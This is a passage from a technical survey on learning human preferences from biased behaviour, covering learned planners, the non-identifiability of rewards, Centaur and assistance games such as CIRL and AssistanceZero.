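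*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) gives the example of a graduate student who loses sleep to meet a deadline and then misses it. A learner that assumes random errors can't distinguish whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Knowing that people usually underestimate how long tasks take resolves the ambiguity. Evans and colleagues' model could represent the student's estimate as a false belief, but a uniform prior over beliefs would not favour underestimation over overestimation.

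The biases may also change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on inferring people's errors assumes that people's policies stay fixed. Alice might learn from her lapses and take Beth's route next week, even though she still wants the same lunch. In *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time*, Wiegand (2026) measured discounting repeatedly and found that it varied systematically within the same person. A designer could add unknowns to cover all this, but three more with ten values each would multiply the number of planner runs by a thousand.

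A partial list of biases can still be useful if it includes the one that causes most of the error. In the doughnut shop example, adding the right value of $k$ is enough to reverse the learner's wrong conclusion. Jacob and colleagues added only a limit on planning, which helped a lot with simulated people but little with real ones. In Evans and colleagues' second experiment, the judges rarely needed an explanation outside the model, but the researchers had designed the walks around the biases the model includes.

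Assuming the wrong bias can do harm, however. Suppose someone who doesn't discount chooses a doughnut worth 6 over a café two steps further on. The café must be worth less than 6 to her, but a learner that assumes $k = 1$ infers only that it is worth less than 18, and may steer her towards a lunch she doesn't want. A designer can check for this by offering the same two options both well in advance and at the door. Hyperbolic discounting predicts that some people will switch, whereas someone who simply prefers doughnuts will choose the doughnut both times.

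## Learning the pattern of human error from data

Any list of biases leaves some out, so one could instead train a neural network to learn how people turn wants into choices. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this with simulated people in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. On average, learning this process allowed them to infer rewards more accurately than assuming the wrong one, but it took thousands of examples and still required assumptions about people.

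### A trainable planner

Shah and colleagues used a value iteration network, a neural network that plans by repeatedly updating the value of every square on a map from the values of nearby squares. It takes a map and a reward, and outputs the probability of each move from each square. The weights in the update are adjustable, so the network can imitate a short-sighted or overcautious planner as well as a perfect one.

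When the reward is known, the learner adjusts the planner's weights until the predicted moves match the observed ones. Once the planner is trained, the learner can hold those weights fixed and adjust the reward instead.

Shah and colleagues tested two settings. In the easier one, the learner has data on what people want in 7,000 tasks, trains its planner on those tasks, and infers what people want in another 1,000. In the harder one, it has no such data for any of its 8,000 tasks but assumes that people plan nearly optimally. It therefore trains its planner to imitate an optimal one on 7,000 simulated tasks, then adjusts the planner together with its estimates of what people want to fit their moves. Both settings assume that a person plans in the same way in every task.

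Each task was a 14 × 14 grid with rewards or penalties on seven squares. There were six kinds of simulated person: one with no bias, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, one who planned only a few steps ahead, and two who overestimated or underestimated the chance that a move would go as intended. Each kind also had a version that made random errors according to softmax. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an optimal planner would obtain by pursuing the inferred reward, averaged over the six kinds:

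| Planner used to infer the reward | People without random errors | People with random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on optimal behaviour | 86.6% | 47.4% |
| Network trained on softmax behaviour | 74.6% | 84.8% |
| Network trained on the people, some rewards known | 86.6% | 92.5% |
| Network trained on the people, no rewards known | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact planning, no bias assumed | 95.8% | 48.1% |

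The two learned planners had the highest overall averages, 89.5% and 86.4%. But for people who made no random errors, the network that learned from 7,000 known rewards did no better than the one that assumed everyone was optimal, even though five of the six people were biased. Shah and colleagues suggest that if a biased person still ends up at the best square, assuming the person is optimal is enough to locate it.

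Exact planning did better than the learned planners for each of these people, even though it ignored their biases. Using a neural network as the planner therefore lost more accuracy than ignoring the biases did, and Shah and colleagues conclude that the approach needs better networks to be practical. Their conclusion is less secure for people who make random errors, for whom exact planning scored as little as 8.7%. They reported only one exact planner, so it is unclear how well an exact planner would have done if it had allowed for the right amount of error.

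The best evidence for learning biases comes from the hyperbolic discounters who also made random errors. For them, the network trained on softmax behaviour scored about 76%, while the one that learned from known rewards scored about 99%. Both networks allowed for random errors, so the second probably did better because it learned how these people discount.

Shah and colleagues recommend a middle ground between flexible planners and known biases. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes keeping softmax but letting the rationality parameter vary with the state, so the model can represent someone who is careful at some junctions and careless at others. This keeps the computation manageable, but without some limit on how the parameter varies, the learner can explain an even split of choices at a junction by either carelessness or indifference.

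### Why simplicity doesn't select the right explanation

Shah and colleagues also fitted the planner and the rewards together without first training the network on optimal behaviour. The inferred rewards yielded only 2.6% of the maximum.

The argument by Armstrong and Mindermann explains why a learner needs some such starting point. Consider again the woman who orders tea, and let $\pi$ be what she does in every situation. Let $R_\pi$ be the reward that gives 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else. Three very different people would behave exactly as she does:

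| How the person decides | What the person wants |
|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | $R_\pi$ |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | $-R_\pi$ |
| Follows $\pi$ as a fixed rule | Nothing (every reward is zero) |

Their case against choosing the simplest explanation has five steps:

1. As before, watching her can't rule out any of the three explanations.
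2. A short program can build any of the three from a description of $\pi$, so each is only slightly longer than that description.
3. Any explanation that fits also yields $\pi$, because a program can apply the planner to the reward. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of $\pi$, and these three are among the shortest.
4. The explanation that we would accept as reasonable contains information that $\pi$ does not, such as which of her choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are.
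5. A learner that prefers short explanations will therefore prefer one of these three to the reasonable one.

Suppose the shortest description of $\pi$ takes 10,000 bits, the three explanations take 10,100 each and the reasonable one takes 10,500. The usual formal version of Occam's razor halves the prior probability for each extra bit, so it makes each of the three $2^{400}$ times as probable as the reasonable one, and more data can't reverse this.

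Armstrong and Mindermann prove the second and third steps for programming languages in which basic operations, such as finding the largest of several numbers, take little code. They argue for the fourth without proving it. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to specify how large this error is for each person and product. Judgments about what is rational also vary between cultures and individuals, which suggests that behaviour alone doesn't determine them.

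The fourth step is open to doubt. People's behaviour may have a short description because they pursue goals. If so, the shortest program for $\pi$ might already contain a reasonable planner and reward. But the reasonable explanation would then only be about as short as the other three, so we still couldn't identify it by choosing the shortest.

Preferring programs that run quickly doesn't solve the problem either, because following a fixed rule takes no longer than producing the behaviour itself. The learner instead needs assumptions that specify what counts as a want or a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions.

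### Which assumptions help

Knowing what people want in some tasks can rule out the three explanations. If we know that a woman wants to leave a maze and she walks towards the exit, she isn't choosing the worst action. If she turns round when we move the exit, she isn't following a fixed route. Shah and colleagues' easier setting relies on this kind of evidence. But this evidence helps explain her café order only if she plans in the café as she does in the maze. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

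Someone also has to know the rewards in the training tasks. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who has a very strong poker hand while her opponent, Bob, bets confidently. If she wants money and judges her chances from the cards, she should call his bet. She should also call if she wants Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and judges her chances from his confidence. A researcher who wrongly records that she wants money will teach the learner a false planner. Examining how Alice reached her decision could show which explanation is right, but only if we knew which parts of her thinking were about the cards and which were about Bob.

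Another option is to ask people whether their choices were mistakes. If a daily smoker says he wishes he could quit, his statement provides information that his smoking does not. The learner then has to assume that his words reflect his wants better than his actions do, and decide which of his words to trust. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study of the Allais paradox, a problem about gambles, in which people disagreed about which answer was rational. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer.

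A designer can also declare how large people's mistakes can be. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) sets an upper limit on how much reward each person loses through mistakes, then keeps every set of rewards that fits all the limits. Suppose the rewards of tea, coffee and juice are never negative and sum to 1, and the woman who always orders tea loses at most 0.1. Rewards of 0 for tea and 0.5 for each of the others are ruled out, because she would lose 0.5. But a reward of one third for each drink still fits, so she may not care what she drinks.

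Observing more people can only shrink the set of possible rewards. Kim and colleagues prove that if these people's behaviour varies enough in the right ways, the best behaviour under the true reward is also nearly optimal under every reward that remains. A reward that is the same everywhere also meets this condition, because it makes all behaviour optimal, so the method needs further rules to choose among the remaining rewards. If the designer sets the limit on someone's error too low, the method may exclude the true reward.

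### Ten thousand pairs of gambles

A network can predict choices well even when it can't identify what people want. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) reviews attempts to predict how people choose between two gambles. In a 2015 competition with 90 pairs of gambles to learn from, models built by psychologists and economists tended to beat standard machine learning. In a later competition with 210 pairs, fairly generic machine-learning models won.

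Peterson and colleagues (2021) then trained neural networks on people's choices between more than 10,000 pairs of gambles. Each network had different restrictions, which corresponded to a theory of choice. In expected utility theory, the score of a gamble is $\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)$, where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $x_i$ and $u$ is its utility. Prospect theory replaces the probability with a weight $w(p_i)$, since people may treat a 10% chance as if it were larger. The networks learned the shapes of $u$ and $w$ that best fit the choices.

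A network without any such restriction predicted choices better than every existing theory when trained on all the data. But a model that mixed the classic theories did equally well, and its realistic structure let it reach high accuracy with far less data.

We can't tell from the shape of $w$ whether people are making a mistake. Suppose someone prefers a 10% chance of £100 to a certain £15. With $w(0.1) = 0.2$ and utility equal to the amount of money, the gamble scores 20 and the certain payment scores 15. If she is overestimating her chances, an adviser should recommend the £15, but if she enjoys long shots, the adviser should leave her alone. Both explanations give the same $w$, so the network would predict the same choices.

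Ho and Griffiths also describe a way to make accurate networks easier to interpret. Agrawal and colleagues trained a neural network on over 10 million judgments about which pedestrians an autonomous car should hit if a crash were unavoidable. They looked for cases that the network predicted better than a simple model did, and used them to improve the simple model until it was about as accurate as the network. This can reveal which features affect people's judgments, though someone still has to decide which of these effects are errors.

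### A language model trained on psychology experiments

Centaur covers a much wider range of choices. To build it, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, converted 160 psychology experiments, with 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices, into text. They trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict what each participant did next. The training left the original model unchanged and added new parameters equal to 0.15% of its size.

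This took about five days on one graphics processor, roughly 1% of the processor time for the final Google Maps model. The figure doesn't include Meta's original training of Llama, and each prediction requires running a model with 70 billion parameters.

The table shows the average negative log-likelihood per response, where lower is better:

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised cognitive model |
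|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the same experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar task with three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | none tested |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a participant made, while 0.56 corresponds to 57%. For new participants, Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. The tests with new tasks are stronger evidence of general ability because memorising patterns from particular experiments is less help in passing them.

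Critics question what this accuracy shows about how people think. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, examined the two-step task, which psychologists use to distinguish planning from habit. They gave other language models a description of the task without training them on it. These models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. This is a good reason to doubt that Centaur's training was necessary to predict choices in this task, but it is weak evidence about the other experiments.

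Binz and colleagues also found that the training made Centaur's internal activity more similar to human brain activity. Da Pelo and colleagues found high similarity in models without such training. They argue that a model trained to match human choices will naturally match them, and that many different mechanisms could produce the same match.

### Accurate predictions and wrong rewards

Like the networks trained on gambles, Centaur can't distinguish what people want from their mistakes, because it predicts choices without modeling reward separately. An assistant that copied Centaur's predictions would repeat people's mistakes along with their sensible choices.

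Fitting a planner and a reward inside the network doesn't necessarily help. Shah and colleagues tested how well each learner predicted moves on new maps, where the rewards were the same but the walls had moved. These are the results for simulated people who planned optimally:

| Learner | Moves predicted correctly | Share of the maximum reward obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and rewards fitted from scratch | 72.4% | 2.6% |
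| Planner learned from known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Exact planning | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The model that predicted moves most accurately inferred the worst rewards. When training starts from scratch, the network can represent a person's goals with any numbers, as long as its planner uses them the same way when predicting moves. But an optimal planner treats those numbers as ordinary rewards and may head for the wrong squares. The low accuracy of exact planning is less worrying than it looks, because several moves are often equally good and the learner may predict one while the person makes another.

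### Learning a person's habits within minutes

Centaur was trained on millions of human choices, but the model in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, by Laidlaw and Dragan, can learn a person's habits from a few minutes of behaviour if it is given their reward function. It does most of its computation before anyone observes the person.

Suppose a woman can walk to work by route A or route B, and B is better by 1. With the rationality parameter at 1, softmax predicts a 27% chance that she takes A each day, even if she took it every day last week. Laidlaw and Dragan instead apply softmax to whole policies:

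$$P(\pi) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, J(\pi)\big)$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of following policy $\pi$. They also assume that people tend to repeat an action in the same situation. With their setting for this tendency, and $J$ equal to the expected reward of a day's walk, the model's probability that she takes route A starts at 33%. It rises to 79% after she takes A once and to 95% after four days in a row.

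There are too many possible policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that turns 1,000 random numbers into a policy. Reinforcement learning adjusted the network until its policies had high rewards but differed from one another. For Overcooked, a game in which two players cook soup together, this took 500 rounds of 100,000 steps each. They then simulated a game with each of 50,000 policies and trained another network to predict the next action from the earlier ones. Once a real person starts playing, the learner only has to run this prediction network.

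In three kitchens, the policy model predicted real players nearly as well as a model trained on other people's games, while softmax did no better than chance. Players did nothing most of the time, which made the comparison harder to interpret. Leaving out the moments when players were idle improved softmax's predictions, but the policy model was still more accurate.

Using the model to infer an unknown reward would require more computation. The learner would need to train a new set of policies for each trial reward, or train one network that takes the reward as an input.

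With the policy model, the learner would also learn less from repeated choices. Suppose the learner starts out undecided between "A is better by 1" and "B is better by 1", and the woman takes A four days in a row. Softmax raises the probability that she prefers A to 98%. The policy model raises it to only 71%, because after the first day she may just be repeating herself. However many days she takes A, this probability never exceeds 73%, the level softmax reaches after one day. The learner would find out more about whether she likes scenic routes by watching her choose between scenic and direct routes in other places, because the model treats her habits in each place as independent.

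## People who respond to the learner: assistance games

In the models so far, people choose as if nobody were trying to learn from them. A woman who knows that an assistant is watching might take the most scenic street in town once, just to show that she likes scenic routes. She might also correct the assistant's mistakes, or wait to see what it does before acting herself. If the assistant treats her demonstration as an ordinary choice, it may draw the wrong conclusion.

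### Sharing a reward that only one player knows

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues point out that making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make it. A good teacher would also show the robot where the spare coffee is and what to do if the pot stays on the heat too long. To model this, they define what researchers now call an assistance game.

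An assistance game is an MDP with two players, a person and a robot. At the start, the person learns the reward parameter $\theta$, which describes what she wants, while the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. At every step, both players see the state and choose an action, and both receive the same reward, $R(s, a_H, a_R; \theta)$. A solution is a pair of policies that maximises the expected total reward. Because the reward is shared, the person benefits when the robot learns what she wants, so teaching doesn't have to be added as a separate goal.

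In one example, a person makes two items and a robot then makes many more. She can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each, while the robot can make 90 of one item or 50 of both. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ and each staple $1-\theta$, and the robot starts out treating every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A literal person, who ignores the robot, makes one of each only if $\theta$ is exactly 0.5. Suppose $\theta = 0.49$ and the robot expects her to be literal:

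| | She makes two staples | She makes one of each |
|---|---|---|
| Value of her items | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Robot's average estimate of $\theta$ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| What the robot makes | 90 staples | 50 of each |
| Value of the robot's items | 45.9 | 50 |
| Total | 46.9 | 51 |

She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. One of each is her best choice when $\theta$ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. So if the robot expects literal behaviour, the person has a reason not to behave literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers to expect this from experienced users.

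They also simulated demonstrations on a grid for 500 different rewards. A robot using maximum-entropy IRL inferred better rewards from demonstrations that took its learning into account than from demonstrations that only maximised reward. The robot did best when it expected the person to make some errors. If it expected almost perfect behaviour, many rewards led to the same path, so the person had no way to show which one was right.

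### Planning for two players

Planning for two players who see different things is much harder than planning for one. Each player's policy must specify an action for every sequence of observations the player might have made. If a player receives one of two signals between actions, a policy for ten actions covers 1,023 sequences. With two actions to choose from, that player alone has $2^{1023}$, or about $10^{308}$, possible policies. The general problem, a decentralised partially observable MDP, is NEXP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. General algorithms for it take doubly exponential time.

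An assistance game is easier because the players share a reward and the only private information is $\theta$, which stays fixed. Because the reward is shared, one coordinator can plan for both players. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who knows only what the robot knows. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the person a decision rule, such as "add bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup". The person applies the rule to her own goal, and the coordinator uses her action to update the probability of each goal.

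The coordinator's problem is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which a single agent plans without seeing the whole state. With 1,000 world states and four possible goals, there are only 4,000 hidden states. The robot doesn't need to remember the game's history, because it can act optimally using just the current world state and the probabilities it assigns to the goals.

But POMDPs are also hard to solve, and in this one the coordinator has very many choices. If the person has five actions and four possible goals, there are $5^4 = 625$ decision rules. If the robot also has five actions, the coordinator has 3,125 joint choices at every step. With ten possible goals, it has about 49 million.

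### Computing the person's response

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remove the decision rules from this list. Their algorithm plans backwards from the last step, so when it reaches an earlier step, it already has plans for everything that comes later. A plan $\sigma$ consists of a robot action $a_R$ and a later plan $v(a_H)$ for each action $a_H$ that the person might take. The algorithm evaluates $\sigma$ in three steps:

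1. For each state $s$, which includes the person's goal, compute the value of what would follow each of her actions:
$$Q_H(s,a_H,\sigma) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a_H,a_R)\,\alpha_{v(a_H)}(s')$$
Here $T$ is the probability of reaching state $s'$, and $\alpha$ is the value of the later plan from there.
2. Use these values to predict how likely she is to take each action, $\pi_H(a_H \mid Q_H)$.
3. Average over her actions to get the value of the whole plan:
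$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{a_H} \pi_H(a_H \mid Q_H)\, Q_H(s,a_H,\sigma)$$

A perfectly rational person takes the action with the highest $Q_H$. With four goals and five actions, the algorithm compares 20 values for each world state and plan, instead of considering 625 rules. It then only has to choose the robot's part of the plan. Malik and colleagues prove that the result is still optimal.

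The second step also allows for people who make mistakes. For example, $\pi_H$ can be a softmax of $Q_H$, or any other model in which the person's choices depend only on these values. Since $Q_H$ accounts for the robot's later responses, she still teaches the robot, but less reliably. Modeling someone who procrastinates or misunderstands the robot would require replacing $Q_H$ with different values, because she misjudges or reweights later outcomes.

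The researchers tested the algorithm on a cooking task. At each step, the person and the robot can each add one ingredient or do nothing, and they receive a reward only if they make the meal she wants. These are the times needed to find the best robot policy with two ingredients:

| Possible recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
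| 4 | Ran out of memory (16 GB) | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | Ran out of memory (16 GB) | 0.31 seconds |

With three recipes, the person has only 27 decision rules, but the modified update was still about 3,500 times faster than the standard method. The saving probably compounds because the algorithm removes these rules at every step of planning. With three ingredients, the standard method did not finish in two hours, while the modified update took five seconds. Combined with approximate planning, the modified update also worked on a version with about $10^{10}$ states.

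### A limit on efficient algorithms

The robot can still have too many plans to list. Suppose a game has one round, in which the person acts and the robot responds to what she did. With five actions each, the robot has $5^5 = 3{,}125$ possible rules for responding. Computing the person's best response avoids listing her 625 rules but not the robot's 3,125. With 20 actions each, the robot would have about $10^{26}$ rules.

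*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies this game over many rounds, with a goal that can change from one round to the next. It gives efficient algorithms that approach at least $1-1/e$, about 63%, of the reward from the best fixed pair of rules. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the problem classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

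The algorithms exploit diminishing returns: once the players have some pairs of signals and responses that work well, another pair adds less. After $T$ rounds, the total shortfall from the 63% target grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, so halving the average shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players start with a shared code that links sequences of human actions to robot rules, halving it takes only about four times as many. These guarantees require the person to follow an algorithm too, so we can't infer from them how quickly a robot would learn to cooperate with an ordinary user.

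### How much teaching helps

In one of Malik and colleagues' examples, the person wants either soup or a sandwich. If she wants soup, her best first move is to add tomatoes, which only the soup needs. If she wants a sandwich, she does nothing for a turn, which looks wasteful but lets the robot infer that she doesn't want soup, because she would otherwise have added tomatoes. A literal person might add an ingredient that both meals need, leaving the robot unsure which meal she wants.

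The table shows how often simulated pairs made the right meal when there were four recipes and three ingredients. Each figure averages two robots, one that assumed a perfectly rational person and one that assumed softmax errors:

| How the person behaved | Robot expected teaching | Robot expected literal behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Taught without errors | 100% | 88% |
| Taught with softmax errors | 97% | 86% |
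| Literal without errors | 71% | 68% |
| Literal with softmax errors | 38% | 43% |

The person's behaviour affected success more than the robot's assumptions about that behaviour. Replacing a person who acted literally with one who taught raised success by roughly 20 to 60 percentage points, while changing the robot's assumptions changed it by at most about 12 points. A designer can program the robot to assume that people teach, but most of the benefit depends on whether they do.

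In a pilot study, 12 people cooked with both kinds of robot. With two, three or four possible recipes, the robots did about equally well. With five, the robot that expected teaching did significantly better, and 10 of the 12 people preferred it overall. But the participants knew which robot expected them to teach, 10 had technical backgrounds, and each game lasted only two steps. These conditions probably made teaching easier than it would be in ordinary use.

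### AssistanceZero: more goals than anyone could list

The modified update has to consider every possible goal, which is impossible in the Minecraft-based building game used in *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025). The person wants to build a particular house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and the assistant can't see the design. There are over $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. Placing or removing a block correctly earns one point, and doing so incorrectly loses one.

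Laidlaw and colleagues avoid planning for two players by choosing a model of the person first and keeping it fixed while the assistant learns. The person then becomes part of the environment, and the assistant's problem is an ordinary POMDP. However, the simulated person no longer works out the best way to teach this particular assistant, and she teaches only to the extent that the model of her already includes teaching.

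They compared eight models of the person, using 18 recorded games by five people. Two models maximised reward, three imitated the recordings, and three combined imitation with a search for good moves, a method called piKL. For imitation and piKL, the table shows the versions trained on all the recordings. Prediction error is the average negative log-likelihood of the actions of people building alone:

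| Model | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising, approximately softmax | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward-maximising, with search | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with search (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward-maximising models built too fast and predicted people badly. Imitation predicted single actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it built too slowly. The piKL model predicted slightly less well than imitation but built at nearly human speed. Assistants trained with piKL models also tended to work best when paired with the other models. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore used piKL for their main assistant, although they would have chosen imitation if they had considered only how well each model predicted the next action.

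A standard reinforcement-learning method, PPO, produced assistants that built at most 7% of the house. Early in training, most of their guesses about where to put blocks were wrong and lost points, so they learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero instead separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program for playing chess and Go, with a neural network that reads the history of the game and predicts both the house and the person's next action. During training, the assistant chooses each action by simulating many possible continuations:

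1. Choose an assistant action that looks promising or that the search has rarely tried.
2. Draw the person's action from the network's predictions.
3. Compute the average reward of the two actions over the predicted goals.
4. Repeat until the simulation reaches a new position, then use the network's estimate of future reward from there.
5. Update the average value of every action along the way.

After these simulations, the assistant favours the actions that the search tried most often. The network predicts the block at each location separately, so the assistant doesn't need to list the possible houses. If brick has an 80% chance of being right in an empty space, placing a brick there earns $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ points on average. If the chance is only 40%, placing it loses 0.2 points on average, so the assistant may do better to wait and watch.

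With an imitation-based model of the person, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and reduced the person's building actions from 200 to 158. Turning off the search after training made no noticeable difference, so most of the extra computation is needed only once, during training.

In the study with real people, each participant built the same house five times. The first was for practice, and then they built it once alone and once with each of three helpers, in random order. On a five-point scale, they rated an expert human's helpfulness at 4.0, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and that of an assistant trained to imitate a human helper at 1.7. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed that after they removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero removed similar ones.

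This is good evidence that an assistance game can produce a useful assistant even with an enormous number of possible goals. It is weaker evidence against RLHF, since Laidlaw and colleagues compared their assistant with the imitation stage that usually comes before RLHF, not with the full method. The participants also had a specific house to build, whereas people who ask for help with a design often haven't decided what they want.

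### When the learner wrongly expects teaching

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask whether it is safer for a robot to expect people to act literally or to teach. In their example, a robot must learn whether it may cross some grass, and it starts with the information that the pavement is allowed. If the grass is also allowed, a literal person uses the grass and the pavement equally often, while a teacher always uses the grass to show the robot that it is allowed.

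Suppose the robot is undecided about whether the grass is allowed and sees someone take the pavement. If it expects literal behaviour, its probability that the grass is allowed falls to one third. If it expects teaching, that probability falls to zero. A robot that wrongly expects literal behaviour learns too little from a teacher, but one that wrongly expects teaching can become certain of something false.

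Milli and Dragan prove that the second error is never less costly than the first in any game with a shared reward. Let $U_{pr}$ be the shared payoff when person $p$ works with robot $r$. Person 0 is literal and person 1 is a teacher, while robots 0 and 1 are the ones that respond best to each of them. Then

$$U_{01} \le U_{00} \le U_{10} \le U_{11}$$

The first and last inequalities hold because each robot responds best to the person it expects. The middle one holds because a teacher is defined as someone who does at least as well with the literal robot as a literal person would. The theorem doesn't apply to someone whose attempts to teach make things worse.

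They then used data from 60 people who had moved around a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost the player points. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would see their moves, and they also received the points the learner scored. As the theorem predicts, a learner that assumed teaching did worse with literal people than a learner that assumed literal behaviour did with teachers. More surprisingly, even with people who were trying to teach, the learner that assumed literal behaviour did at least as well as the one that assumed teaching.

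One reason is that people vary. The literal model better described 30% of the people in the teaching group. In simulations, this variation reduced the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching to about 90%, but that robot was still more accurate than the literal one. Real teachers must therefore also differ from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan did not identify.

Giving the robot a mixture of the two models, which predicted the demonstrations much better, didn't improve its inferences. Milli and Dragan give a small example of how better prediction can even make inference worse. Suppose three people want one thing, say tea, and six want another, say coffee. Each person sends one of three signals:

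| | Signal 1 | Signal 2 | Signal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants tea | 2 people | 1 person | None |
| Wants coffee | None | 2 people | 4 people |

Model A matches these frequencies exactly. Model B is the same except that it swaps the frequencies of signals 2 and 3 for people who want coffee. The observed signals are four times as likely under model A as under model B. But signals 1 and 3 reveal what someone wants under either model, so the choice of model can affect only what is inferred from signal 2.

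If the robot initially considers tea and coffee equally likely, model A leaves it undecided after signal 2, while model B gives coffee a two-thirds chance. Two of the three people who sent signal 2 did want coffee, so model B leads to better inferences, but only because its error offsets the robot's wrong prior. If the robot knew that twice as many people want coffee as tea, model A would also give coffee a two-thirds chance.

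These results are a reason for caution about Malik and colleagues' pilot, in which people knew which robot expected teaching. Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach, possibly by making them simpler, rather than relying on a detailed model of how people teach.

### People who are still learning what they like

An assistance game assumes that the person knows the reward from the start. But someone who has just joined a film service may have to try several genres before she knows which she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* examines what an observer can infer from the choices a person makes while she is still learning what she likes. The observer doesn't recommend anything, so this is not yet an assistance game.

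Suppose we know only that she is a no-regret learner, meaning her average loss compared with always choosing the best option shrinks to zero. The observer can do almost as well as she does by assuming her latest choice is her favourite. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the observer's total loss exceeds hers by at most 1. However, no method can reliably infer the rest of her preferences. For instance, if she always watches thrillers, she might love them or like every genre equally.

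The observer can learn more if she keeps making softmax errors while her own estimates of the rewards improve. It records how often she chooses each genre and inverts the softmax formula. If the shares are 60% thrillers, 30% comedies and 10% documentaries, and the rationality parameter is 1, it infers that thrillers are worth $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ more than comedies and comedies $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ more than documentaries. Her early experiments distort these shares, but less so as she makes more choices.

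If the total error in her estimates grows as the square root of the number of choices, the bound on the observer's average error falls at about the rate of ordinary sampling error, so her inexperience doesn't change the rate at which the observer learns. But the bound is much looser when she rarely chooses some of the options. It also requires that the observer know her rationality parameter and that her underlying tastes stay fixed while she discovers them.

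An assistant that recommended films would also affect which ones she tried, and so what she learned about her own tastes. The paper cites a 2019 study by Chan and colleagues in which a robot helps someone who is still learning which options are best. That study covers how to help the person but not how to infer her full reward, and combining the two remains an open problem.

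## Comparing the cases and choosing a model

A more realistic choice model can make the likelihood slower to compute, make the best parameters harder to find, require more data, or leave several answers that no amount of data can distinguish. The table shows which of these problems grew in each of the eight cases.

| Case | What the model added | What became harder | What reduced the cost | Gain |
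|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing responses | Any probability for each pair | Data, and finding the best policy | Networks that generalise across pairs; self-play | Can represent cycles |
| Similar options | Correlated shocks | All four, depending on the model | Explicit formulas; simulation; varying the options | Better predictions when options change |
| Annotators who disagree | Several types of people | Search, data, identifiability | Longer rankings; recording who gave each answer | Can aim for average reward instead of wins |
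| Engine replacement | Planning for the future | Likelihood, identifiability | Using observed choices in place of planning; fixing one action's reward | Plausible running costs |
| Route choice | A limit on how far ahead drivers compare routes | Nothing in practice | None needed | Faster training, routes at least as good |
| Temptation and false beliefs | Changes of mind and mistaken plans | Likelihood, search, identifiability | Restricting the possible rewards | Can recognise a repeated choice as a lapse |
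| Learned patterns of error | A trainable planner | Search, data, identifiability | Tasks with known rewards | Better rewards for some simulated people |
| People who teach | A person who responds to the learner | Likelihood | Computing the person's response directly | Fewer misunderstandings if people do teach |

### Why route choice was cheaper

Only the Google Maps model made learning less demanding overall. It no longer assumed that drivers weigh up every route to the destination, which they probably can't do, so the learner didn't have to simulate this. The other seven models mostly added something to compute or estimate, such as a correlation, a second type of annotator or a false belief.

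Limiting planning doesn't always reduce computation. When researchers also inferred each person's planning depth, the extra computation ranged from almost none to about four times as much, depending on whether one planning run could serve every depth. In contrast, the LESS model of similar movements sometimes needed fewer sampled movements to give stable results.

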